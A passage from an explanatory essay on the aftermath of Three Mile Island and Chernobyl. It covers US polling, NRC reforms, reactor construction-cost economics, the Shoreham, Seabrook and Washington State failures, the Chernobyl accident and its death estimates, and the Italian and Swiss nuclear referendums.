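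Some newspapers reacted calmly. The *Wall Street Journal* pointed out that nobody had been hurt, and many commentators assumed that the industry would recover. But unlike the Browns Ferry fire, Three Mile Island was a danger that television could cover for five days while nobody could predict how it would end.

### Public opinion

Polls taken within about a week of the accident found less support for new reactors, though the size of the fall depends on the poll. Walker gives these results from the *New York Times* and CBS, and from Harris:

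| Poll and question | In favour before | In favour just after | Opposed just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*–CBS: build more plants | 69% (July 1977) | 46% | 41% |
| *New York Times*–CBS: build one in your community | 55% (July 1977) | 38% | 56% |
| Harris: build more plants | 57% (October 1978) | 52% | 42% |

The first two comparisons start 20 months before the accident, so some of the decline may have happened before it. Harris, which had asked its question only five months before the accident, found a drop of just five points. A Cambridge Reports poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* suggests a divided reaction. In that poll, 42 percent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not changed their opinion.

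The standard collection of the polls is *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994), by Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. In their data, support for building more plants fell from about 60 percent to about 45, while opposition rose from about 30 percent to about 45. Support recovered somewhat within a few months and then fell again, perhaps because official investigations put the accident back in the news. Opponents outnumbered supporters for most of the 1980s. In May 1986, just after Chernobyl, 78 percent of respondents in an ABC News–*Washington Post* poll opposed building more plants.

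The accident turned many Americans against expanding nuclear power, but most still wanted to keep the existing reactors. In April 1979, 65 percent told Gallup that they opposed closing all operating plants. Even after Chernobyl, a majority opposed closing them, by 54 to 41 percent.

The accident also gave the anti-nuclear movement a national audience. On 6 May 1979, between 65,000 and 75,000 people rallied in Washington, the country's largest protest against nuclear power until then. Most residents near the plant at first approved of the way the government had managed the accident, but approval fell from 69 percent in April 1979 to 32 percent the following March. That month, people at public meetings swore at NRC staff who had come to discuss releasing the remaining radioactive gas.

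### The Kemeny Commission and the licensing pause

Two weeks after the accident, Carter set up a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House kept anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power off the commission. The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, and that the basic problems were "people-related": poor training, confusing control rooms, and managers and regulators who had not passed on what they knew. It concluded that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

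The commission had no mandate to decide whether the country should keep building reactors, but a proposal to recommend a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of its members. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the report had "no teeth". A moratorium would have stopped few projects immediately, since utilities had nearly ceased to order reactors. But lenders and state governments might have taken notice if an official panel of people chosen for their open minds had told the country to stop.

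The NRC had suspended new construction permits and operating licences while it decided what to change. In December Carter supported this pause but urged the agency to end it within six months. He called nuclear power a "last resort" but said the country could not abandon it. He appointed a new chairman to replace Hendrie, but rejected the Kemeny Commission's proposal to put a single administrator in charge of the agency. In February 1980 the NRC began allowing new plants to load fuel and run at low power, and in August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident, for the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia.

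The pause was therefore a restraint that both the president and the regulator intended to be temporary. It still hurt companies with nearly finished plants, because each month without a licence added interest to the cost of a plant. In late 1979 the White House expected 38 new reactors to be ready by the end of 1982.

### The TMI Action Plan

In May 1980 the NRC gathered the lessons of several investigations into one programme, the TMI Action Plan. In November it issued a detailed list of the changes it required plant owners to make.

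Many of these changes addressed particular failures in the accident. Owners had to install instruments that showed directly whether relief valves were open, and others that warned when the core was short of cooling. They had to put an engineer on every shift to advise the operators, rewrite emergency procedures, review the layout of control rooms and make more use of simulators in training. They also had to add ways to vent hydrogen from the reactor and better instruments to measure radiation during an accident. The NRC installed direct telephone lines to every operating plant, sped up a programme to station inspectors at each one, and opened an office to search the industry's operating records for warnings like Davis-Besse.

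Congress also strengthened the NRC's power to punish violations. The NRC had cited Met Ed for 148 violations and fined it $155,000, then a record, but the fines would have totaled $725,000 without a legal cap. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the new federal standards brought harsher penalties and the NRC hired 146 inspectors.

Nearly all of this was safety reform, but many of the requirements were backfits that applied to plants under construction as well as those in operation. A company with a half-built reactor might have to redesign systems it had already installed, which some companies could not afford to do.

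### A veto for states and counties

Events on the Friday of the accident had shown that nobody was ready for a large evacuation. The counties nearest the plant had plans for a five-mile radius, but officials were already discussing ten miles that day. Only 11 of the 41 states with nuclear emergency plans had obtained the NRC's formal approval, which the law did not require, and Pennsylvania was not among the 11.

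The NRC now required emergency planning for two zones around each plant. Authorities had to be ready to protect people within about ten miles from direct exposure, by evacuation if necessary, and to deal with contaminated food and milk within about fifty miles. In August 1980 the agency ruled that it would not approve a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. Owners of existing plants also had to develop adequate procedures.

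This rule gave state and local governments a new power to hinder the licensing of a reactor. Federal law reserved radiation safety to the NRC, so a county could not reject a reactor on the grounds that its design was dangerous. But an evacuation depends on local police, road crews, school buses and shelters, and neither the utility nor the NRC could order a county to provide them. If the county refused, the utility would struggle to show that its evacuation plan could work, which it had to do to get a licence.

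The industry and many members of Congress anticipated this, and some warned the NRC that a state could block a nuclear plant simply by not submitting an emergency plan. In July 1979 the Senate voted three times on proposals to let the federal government supply plans for states that refused to cooperate. All three failed narrowly, because opponents thought emergency planning was a matter for the states. When the NRC issued the rule the next year, it said it expected state and local officials to act as partners.

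The veto existed only in practice, since the NRC still made the final decision and could try to work around a refusal. But because the test came at the operating licence stage, a county could block a plant after its owner had spent nearly all the money. Opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire later used this.

### The industry inspects itself

Utility executives wanted reform because another accident anywhere in the country could ruin all of them, however well they ran their own reactors. They also wanted to keep the NRC from telling them how to manage their companies. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million a year and plans for a staff of 200.

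INPO sets standards and sends teams to examine how well each plant meets them. The teams include experienced people from other utilities, who know what good practice looks like and are harder to mislead than outsiders. INPO gives each plant a rating and discusses its findings with the company's senior executives, but publishes neither. At private meetings, chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Walker cites a scholar who called the method "management by embarrassment".

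A poor INPO rating can embarrass a reactor's owner and also raise its insurance premiums, even if the plant has broken no federal rule. American reactor owners buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

The industry's record improved. In the 1970s American reactors produced about 50 to 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at constant full power, and a decade later about 70 percent. From the mid-1980s emergency shutdowns and safety system failures became less common, and workers received less radiation. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was changing its rules and inspections in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

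A scandal at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows INPO's limits as well as its influence. In 1987, seven years after INPO began its work, operators and supervisors at the plant were found to have routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years. INPO then pressed the board of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to replace the company's top executives, and the board did so.

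### Sweden's referendum

The accident also changed policy abroad. In Sweden, nuclear power had divided the parties for years, and the Centre Party had campaigned against it in the 1976 election. The Social Democrats, who had built up the nuclear programme, had resisted calls for a referendum but agreed to one within about a week of the accident.

Swedes voted on 23 March 1980. Six reactors were in operation, and another six were finished or under construction. The ballot offered three choices, all of which led to an eventual phase-out:

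| Option | Main terms | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity and jobs allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Build no more, and close the six operating reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

The remaining 3.3 percent of ballots were blank. The vote was advisory, and its meaning was open to dispute. No option on the ballot would have kept nuclear power indefinitely, so the result does not measure how many Swedes wanted that. Lines 1 and 2, which both supported using all twelve reactors, together won 58 percent, while a large minority voted for a rapid exit.

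Parliament decided later that year that Sweden would build no reactors beyond the twelve and would close them all by 2010. The utilities finished the remaining six by 1985, doubling the number in operation.

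## How new rules and delay became cancellations and bankruptcies

The safety changes that followed Three Mile Island were affordable on their own. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that they added about 10 percent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 percent to the material cost. Yet Poberejsky and Gex count 32 reactors that American utilities abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, part of a 1984 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that by 1983 utilities had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on cancelled projects at just 26 sites. The rules probably did most of their harm indirectly, because they applied to plants already under construction with borrowed money.

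### From a backfit to a bill

An engineer can move a pipe on a drawing in a few hours, but if the pipe has to pass through a steel beam that is already in place, someone must cut or strengthen the beam, or redesign the piping, while other crews wait. Paperwork added to the delay. When one part blocked another at Diablo Canyon in California, the crew had to tag the conflict, send it to an engineer and work elsewhere for days or weeks until an approved drawing came back. This happened thousands of times. The Institute for Progress also describes a 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites, who lost about 11 hours a week for lack of materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Because the scope of the job kept changing, many utilities had to pay contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave the contractors little reason to keep costs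 down.

Rework delayed construction, which added interest costs. The Energy Economic Data Base, a set of cost models that an engineering firm prepared for the Department of Energy, shows how much by describing two versions of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. One version reflects the best-run American projects at the time, and the other reflects the median project.

Suppose the owner spends the overnight cost C evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, compounded continuously. A dollar spent at time t has grown to e^(r(T − t)) dollars when the plant is finished. Averaging this over the whole period gives:

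Cost at completion = C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At an interest rate of 12 percent, the two plants compare as follows:

| | Well-run project | Median project |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost | $1.456 billion | $2.529 billion |
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months |
| Multiplier for interest | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Interest during construction | $0.68 billion | $1.77 billion |
| Cost at completion | $2.13 billion | $4.30 billion |

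The gap between the two plants grows from about $1.1 billion in overnight cost to about $2.2 billion in final cost. The extra 26 months alone would add about $340 million to the cheaper plant, but they add about $590 million to the more expensive one because interest accrues on a larger debt.

The 12 percent rate is illustrative. It is close to what utilities paid for capital in the early 1980s, but it includes inflation, while the reference costs are in 1987 dollars. At 4 percent, the totals would be about $1.6 billion and $3.0 billion.

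The formula also spreads any delay across the whole construction period. A delay at the end costs more, because by then the owner has borrowed the full amount. If the $4.3 billion plant stood finished for a year without a licence, interest at 12 percent would add about $550 million, or $1.5 million a day.

### Regulators or managers

People still argue about who was to blame for the overruns, partly because the answer affects how strictly governments should regulate reactors now. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff has supplied evidence for both sides. He spoke at the anti-nuclear rally in Washington in May 1979 and published a standard work on reactor costs in 1981. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), a page about his work, he supports building more reactors and calls the company that built the Vogtle plant in Georgia a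 "serial incompetent manager".

Komanoff's figures exclude interest and are in 1982 dollars. A typical plant cost about $430 per kilowatt if completed in 1971 and $1,020 if completed in 1978, so costs had more than doubled before the Three Mile Island accident. The median for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. In his 1981 book, he attributed much of the rise to new safety requirements, many of which regulators introduced during construction, and described an "environment of constant change" in which nobody could control or even estimate costs.

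Comparisons between pairs of plants support him. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor, completed in 1983, cost about 50 percent more than the first, completed in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than the two it had finished at Zion a decade earlier. In each case the company meant the later plant to match the earlier one, apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management. An experienced builder is unlikely to have become so much worse at the same job, so changing rules are the most obvious explanation.

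But companies working under the same rules got very different results. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put the cost of Duke Power's two McGuire reactors at $840 per kilowatt and that of Long Island's Shoreham at $3,500. Some of this gap reflected location rather than competence, since high wages and short building seasons made plants in the Northeast 30 to 40 percent more expensive. Experience also lowered a utility's costs, by 8 to 10 percent for each plant site it had built before, according to Komanoff. St. Lucie 2 cost more than its twin but took only six years to build, even though the Three Mile Island accident happened during construction.

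*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items and tracks them through the Energy Economic Data Base from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the rise in cost. We would expect this if plants were constantly being redesigned, but it doesn't show who was responsible, because an engineer may redraw a pipe after the NRC changes a rule or after noticing that the first drawing was wrong.

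The same study is often quoted for a second figure, as when the Institute for Progress takes it to show that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. The 30 percent comes from a much narrower calculation of how far inspectors and other safety staff on site slowed the work. That calculation covers the years 1976 to 2017 and only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant. Regulation may also have contributed to the study's other categories, so the true share for a whole plant could be higher or lower. The clearest sign of the accident in Eash-Gates and colleagues' data is a steep fall between 1979 and 1980 in the amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour.

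*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared many more plants, using overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Pielke cites its American results, in which reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident, since a slow and troubled project was more likely than a quick one to be unfinished in March 1979. Costs were also rising fast before the accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* gives a rise of 190 percent among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before it.

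Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that overnight costs leave out interest and so hide much of the effect of delay. They accept that the accident raised costs through new rules, longer construction and more expensive financing.

The most direct attempt to divide the blame is recent. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, model how the well-run plant in the table above could turn into the median one:

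| Party | Share of extra cost caused | Share of extra time caused |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

These results come from a stylised model with some guessed inputs, and the regulator's share depends heavily on one of them. Forsyth and colleagues attribute to the NRC all the rework that came from starting before a design was complete, though they grant that the designers must have caused some of it. If they assume less capable subcontractors, the subcontractors' share of the cost rises from 26 to 38 percent. They also set interest at only 4 percent, which makes late deliveries look cheap. The model does show how a company can pay heavily for somebody else's mistake. Eighteen percent of the overrun went to lenders, who caused none of it.

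This evidence partly supports both sides of the argument. Changing rules probably raised costs for everyone, but they would have hurt most where a utility's managers had chosen to start building with little experience and with most of the drawings still to do.

### Earnings on paper

Even a well-run utility could run short of cash while building a reactor. During construction, accounting rules let it record as income a return that it expected to collect from customers later. OTA found that by the early 1980s these paper earnings made up almost half of the industry's return on equity. Shareholders expected cash dividends, and some companies paid out more than they had earned. A state commission could help by letting a utility charge customers for a plant before it opened, but this was unpopular, and eight states banned it.

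Opening the plant brought a different problem, a sudden price increase known as rate shock. The rate base is largest when a plant enters service and shrinks as the plant ages, while inflation erodes the value of later payments. In OTA's example, with inflation at 7 percent, a reactor's electricity costs 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first year and 1.5 cents in the twentieth, in constant dollars. A small utility with a large new reactor might have to raise its prices by 20 to 30 percent in one year. Indiana's commission devised a plan to raise prices more gradually for the two Marble Hill reactors, but the state legislature blocked it. The owner abandoned the plant in 1984, after spending about $2.5 billion.

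Utilities' credit had been weakening since the 1960s, and by 1981, according to OTA, fewer than a quarter of them had one of Standard & Poor's two highest credit ratings. Many would therefore have struggled to finance another year's delay when the new rules arrived.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) planned Shoreham in the 1960s, enlarged the reactor from about 540 to 820 megawatts, and received its construction permit in 1973. By 1980, before anyone had refused to plan an evacuation, NRRI, a research institute serving state regulators, expected the plant to cost at least five times the first estimate (NRRI 1980).

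The plant stood on the north shore of Long Island, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. People east of the plant could leave by road only by driving towards it. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County decided that no plan could evacuate residents safely and refused to adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Under the rule the NRC adopted after Three Mile Island, LILCO needed a workable plan to get its operating licence, so it proposed to run an evacuation with its own employees. A state court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no legal power to direct traffic or carry out other police duties.

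By then the reactor was essentially complete. LILCO ran it at up to 5 percent of full power in July 1985, enough to test the equipment and make it radioactive but not to earn any money, and interest kept accumulating. The company had stopped paying dividends on its ordinary shares in 1984, and in 1985 the state commission refused to let it charge customers for about $1.4 billion of the cost because it found that management had spent the money imprudently.

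In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could judge a utility's own emergency plan on the assumption that state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. It granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. This came too late to save the plant, because LILCO had agreed two months earlier to transfer it to the state for one dollar, in return for a series of price increases that would keep the company solvent. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never operated commercially. Long Island's electricity customers paid for most of it over the following decades.

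Shoreham is the clearest case of the accident stopping a particular reactor, because the county's power to obstruct the licence came from a rule that the accident had produced. Poor management also mattered, since a cheaper plant finished a few years earlier would have had its licence before the county voted.

### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire led a group of utilities that planned two reactors at Seabrook, on the coast, for a little under $1 billion. The company was small for such a project, though it owned only about a third of the plant. The site was already famous before Three Mile Island because police had arrested more than 1,400 protesters there in the spring of 1977. In 1979 New Hampshire barred utilities from charging customers for a plant before it was in service, so from then on the company had to borrow for its whole share of the construction cost.

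Seabrook's owners stopped work on the second reactor in 1984 and finished the first in 1986. The plant is about two miles from Massachusetts, and six towns there lay within the ten-mile emergency zone. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for the towns. The plant then stood idle while its owners argued for a licence.

Public Service Company asked the courts to overturn the 1979 law so that it could start charging. On 26 January 1988 New Hampshire's supreme court upheld the law. Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, the first large investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression.

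The NRC's rule change came too late for Shoreham but allowed Seabrook to open. The reactor, which cost more than $6 billion, received its full-power licence in March 1990, entered service that summer and still runs. Northeast Utilities took over the bankrupt company under a plan that raised customers' prices by 5.5 percent a year for seven years.

Massachusetts delayed the plant but did not stop it, and the delay was enough to ruin the company. Nearly four years passed between the plant's completion and its licence, and at 12 percent interest an unpaid debt grows by more than half in that time.

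### The Washington State default

Public ownership did not always protect a project. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency that local public utilities had set up, began building five reactors of three different designs at once. The agency had no shareholders and paid no income tax, and investors bought its bonds readily. But the estimated cost rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, and the growth in demand that was supposed to pay for the plants never came.

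The federal Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from dams in the region, backed the bonds for the first three reactors. For the fourth and fifth, 88 local utilities had promised to pay whether or not the plants ever produced power. The Washington Public Power Supply System cancelled those two in January 1982, with $2.25 billion of their bonds outstanding. Several utilities then refused to pay, and many of their customers were furious about paying for two abandoned plants. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's local utilities had never had the authority to make that promise. The Supply System defaulted on the bonds the next month, then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

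The guaranteed reactors did little better, although their bondholders were paid. Only the second opened, in 1984. The agency stopped work on the third and shelved the first, which was 60 percent complete and had cost $2.1 billion, according to OTA.

Three Mile Island mattered less to the Supply System than it did on Long Island. New rules added to the rework, but the agency had also taken on five large reactors with little experience, because of a bad forecast, and had to keep borrowing as interest rates rose. The default also shows that public ownership doesn't remove commercial exposure, since the Supply System still needed private investors to buy its bonds and courts to enforce its contracts.

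### Shareholders, commissions and competitors

Investors began to treat reactors as a special risk soon after Three Mile Island. Economists measure such reactions with event studies, which compare a share's return around an event with the return expected from movements in the whole market. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) and *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) both found that shares in utilities with reactors did worse after the accident than shares in utilities without them. *The Effect of Chernobyl on Electric-Utility Stock Prices* (Fields and Janjigian, 1989) found a similar difference among American companies in 1986, even though no American utility used the Chernobyl type of reactor.

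These studies cover short periods, so they show what investors feared rather than what the accidents eventually cost. The fear was reasonable, because cleaning up after an accident could cost the owner more than $1 billion, plus the price of replacement power, and OTA noted that insurance would cover only a fraction of the total. An accident at another company's plant could also lead to new rules, requiring backfits that cost a sizeable share of a reactor's original price.

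Prudence reviews also worried shareholders. Shoreham's $1.4 billion was among the largest disallowances, and commissions in several other states disallowed hundreds of millions of dollars each. In 1985 Komanoff estimated that the total loss on the roughly fifty reactors finished, cancelled or still under construction after 1982 might reach $100 billion, and said investors, customers and regulators were already fighting over who should bear it. Customers often had a good case, because they had not chosen the projects and some companies had managed them badly. But this made ordering another reactor a very poor bet for a utility, since customers would get most of the benefit through lower prices if the plant came in under budget, while shareholders might have to absorb the loss if it went over.

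Utilities also had a new way to avoid building power plants. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) required them to buy electricity from certain independent producers, mainly small renewable plants and cogenerators (factories and other sites that produce heat and electricity together). The price could be as high as the utility's avoided cost, meaning what it would have spent to generate the same power itself or buy it elsewhere. If a utility's next plant would have been expensive, its avoided cost was high, so independent producers could get an attractive price.

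Legal challenges held the Act back until 1983, but in the later 1980s it gave utilities a less financially risky way to meet new demand. They could contract with an independent producer and pay only for the electricity it delivered. If the plant ran late or over budget, the producer's investors took the loss.

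## Chernobyl and the national decisions that followed, 1986 to 1991

American utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978, so by 1986 the country had few new plans that another accident could stop. Other countries still intended to build. The Soviet Union had one of the world's largest reactor programmes, Poland was building its first plant, and the Italian and Dutch governments and Finland's utilities wanted more reactors. Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl killed workers within weeks and contaminated land and food across national borders.

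### The test

Chernobyl's fourth unit was an RBMK, a Soviet design that could generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Its fuel sat in tubes that ran through a large stack of graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium. Ordinary water flowed through the tubes to carry away the heat, and it also absorbed some of the neutrons. If the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so the chain reaction could speed up and boil more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are steam bubbles. In most American reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling it away weakens the chain reaction.

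At normal power other effects kept an RBMK stable. But on 25 April 1986 the operators were reducing power to test whether the turbine, as it spun to a stop, could run the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. The test was to run at about 700 megawatts of heat, a little over a fifth of full power. Because the grid still needed electricity, the operators first had to hold the reactor at half power for about eleven hours.

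Shortly after midnight the power fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. By then xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to overcome it. They could get the power up only to 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why this state was so dangerous. With so few rods in the core, steam had a much stronger effect on the chain reaction than usual. The water was also entering the core close to its boiling point, so a slight disturbance could produce a lot of steam. A rule required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. The equipment that calculated this number was about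 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

### The explosion

The test began at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April. As the turbine slowed, four of the eight main pumps slowed with it, and more of the water in the core turned to steam. At 1.23:40, according to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button on the foreman's instructions.

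The shutdown rods had a serious design flaw. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, a 1.25-metre column of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could speed up the chain reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast.

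The fuel overheated and burst the tubes that held it. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from about two broken tubes, but many more broke. The pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, tearing open the remaining tubes, and explosions wrecked the building. The plant had no American-style containment building. Fire helped carry radioactive material high into the air, and the release lasted about ten days.

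Specialists still disagree about whether the slowing pumps or the rods set off the final surge. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but they considered this less important than the fact that the rods' flaw existed and was already known. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered it in 1983, and the chief designer told other plants that he would correct it but did not. The industry had also had a warning before Three Mile Island, when a valve stuck at Davis-Besse.

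Soviet experts did not mention the flaw when they described the accident in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA's advisers at first accepted this. In 1992 the advisers moved much of the blame to the design and to weak regulation, and withdrew several of the charges against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The advisers still thought the operators had been badly wrong to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition.

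### Fallout and early deaths

The Chernobyl reactor released about 48 million curies of iodine-131, compared with fewer than 20 at Three Mile Island. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) reports that caesium-137, a longer-lived fission product, contaminated 3,110 square kilometres heavily enough to require evacuation. The authorities moved 116,000 people out after the accident and another 230,000 in later years, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* (2006).

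Much of the fallout landed far from the plant, in places where it rained. Sweden received about 5 percent of the caesium-137, a figure quoted in *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden before and after the Chernobyl nuclear power plant accident*. Several governments restricted the sale of milk or fresh vegetables that spring. People who had never lived near a reactor had to ask whether their food was safe, which helps explain why an accident in Ukraine became a domestic political issue in Italy and West Germany.

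There is little dispute about the number of early deaths. UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, counts two workers who died in the immediate aftermath and 134 staff and emergency workers who developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness caused by a very high dose. Of those 134, 28 died. In *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026), Gale, a doctor who helped treat the victims in Moscow, puts the early deaths at 32.

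Thyroid cancer, caused by iodine-131 in the milk that children drank, is the clearest long-term effect. By 2005, doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the most affected parts of Russia had found thyroid cancer in more than 6,000 people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of them had died. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of these cases to the radiation. Some of the others would have occurred anyway, and mass screening may have revealed cancers that doctors would otherwise have missed. The increase began about five years after the accident, too late to influence most of the national decisions about reactors.

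### Why the estimates range from thousands to hundreds of thousands

Estimates of the total number of deaths depend on a model, because any other cancers that Chernobyl caused are too few to show up in national statistics. The usual method assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Researchers call this the linear no-threshold model. In its simplest form:

Expected deaths = number of people × average dose × risk of death per unit of dose

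*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018) projected deaths up to 2065 for most of Europe and compared the result with earlier projections for smaller groups. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) extended the calculation to the whole world. Doses here are in millisieverts (mSv). An average European receives about 20 mSv from natural sources over twenty years.

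| People included | Number | Average dose | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 |
| The same people, plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 |
| Most of Europe | about 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
| The world | not given | not given | 27,000 (range 12,000 to 57,000) |

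The totals differ mainly because they cover different populations. In Europe, 570 million people received 0.5 mSv each, a combined dose of 285,000 person-sieverts. At Gronlund's rate of 0.057 deaths per person-sievert, that gives about 16,000 deaths, which matches Cardis and colleagues' figure. Both used risk estimates from the same US National Academy of Sciences report, so the match is not independent confirmation.

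Most of the people covered by the larger death estimates received very small doses, and nobody has shown directly that such doses cause cancer. UNSCEAR therefore refuses to project a total for them, citing "unacceptable uncertainties". Gale calls the projections unverifiable. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues gives a far higher figure of more than 230,000 cancer deaths worldwide. Gronlund discounts this figure because the book's method of combining sources is unclear and some of the sources did not meet ordinary scientific standards. If the linear model holds at low doses, a total in the tens of thousands is reasonable, but the true number could be much lower.

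### Italy

Italy went furthest in response to the accident. Its 1975 energy plan had called for more than 46,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990. Later plans were smaller, and by 1986 the country had three working reactors with a combined capacity of less than 1,300 megawatts. The state-owned utility, Enel, was building one more plant at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome.

Italian referendums can repeal laws but not make them, so opponents of nuclear power had to find laws whose repeal would hinder it. In November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal three. The first let the national government choose a site for a plant when the regional authorities had failed to, the second paid municipalities that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and the third allowed Enel to take part in nuclear projects abroad. *Resisted Technological Temptation*, a 2023 case study by the research group AI Impacts,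 reports that the anti-nuclear side won each referendum with 70 to 80 percent of the vote.

The government chose to end the programme after seeing the result, although none of these votes required Enel to close a reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, an industry account, says that the Latina reactor closed in December 1987 and that work stopped on a new plant at Trino. The government later had the nearly finished Montalto plant converted to burn fossil fuels. Caorso, the largest working reactor, had stopped for refuelling in October 1986 and never restarted. The government permanently closed Caorso and the old reactor at Trino in July 1990. According to the IAEA, the government still excluded nuclear power after a five-year moratorium expired in 1993.

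Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, calls Italy the most direct case of a country abandoning nuclear power because of Chernobyl. That seems right, although Italy's nuclear programme was already far behind its targets and the country had little nuclear electricity to replace. Enel, the state-owned utility, had no private shareholders to frighten and did not depend on a regulator like the US state commissions that had ruled on American reactors. But state ownership protected its reactors only while the government wanted them, and the referendum made them a political liability.

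### Switzerland

Swiss citizens can force a national vote by collecting enough signatures, and opponents of nuclear power had done so before Chernobyl. In 1979 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to restrict reactors, and in 1984 they rejected another. In 1987, according to Année Politique Suisse, campaigners submitted two more, one to stop new plants for ten years and one to phase out the existing ones.

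The government and parliament opposed both the moratorium and the phase-out. On 23 September 1990 voters accepted the moratorium with 54.5 percent in favour, on a turnout of 39.2 percent, according to Swissvotes, a database at the University of Bern. The same day they rejected the phase-out, and the country's five reactors kept running. The phase-out lost by 915,739 votes to 816,289, according to the official notice of the results, *Résultat de la votation populaire* (entscheidsuche.ch, 1991).

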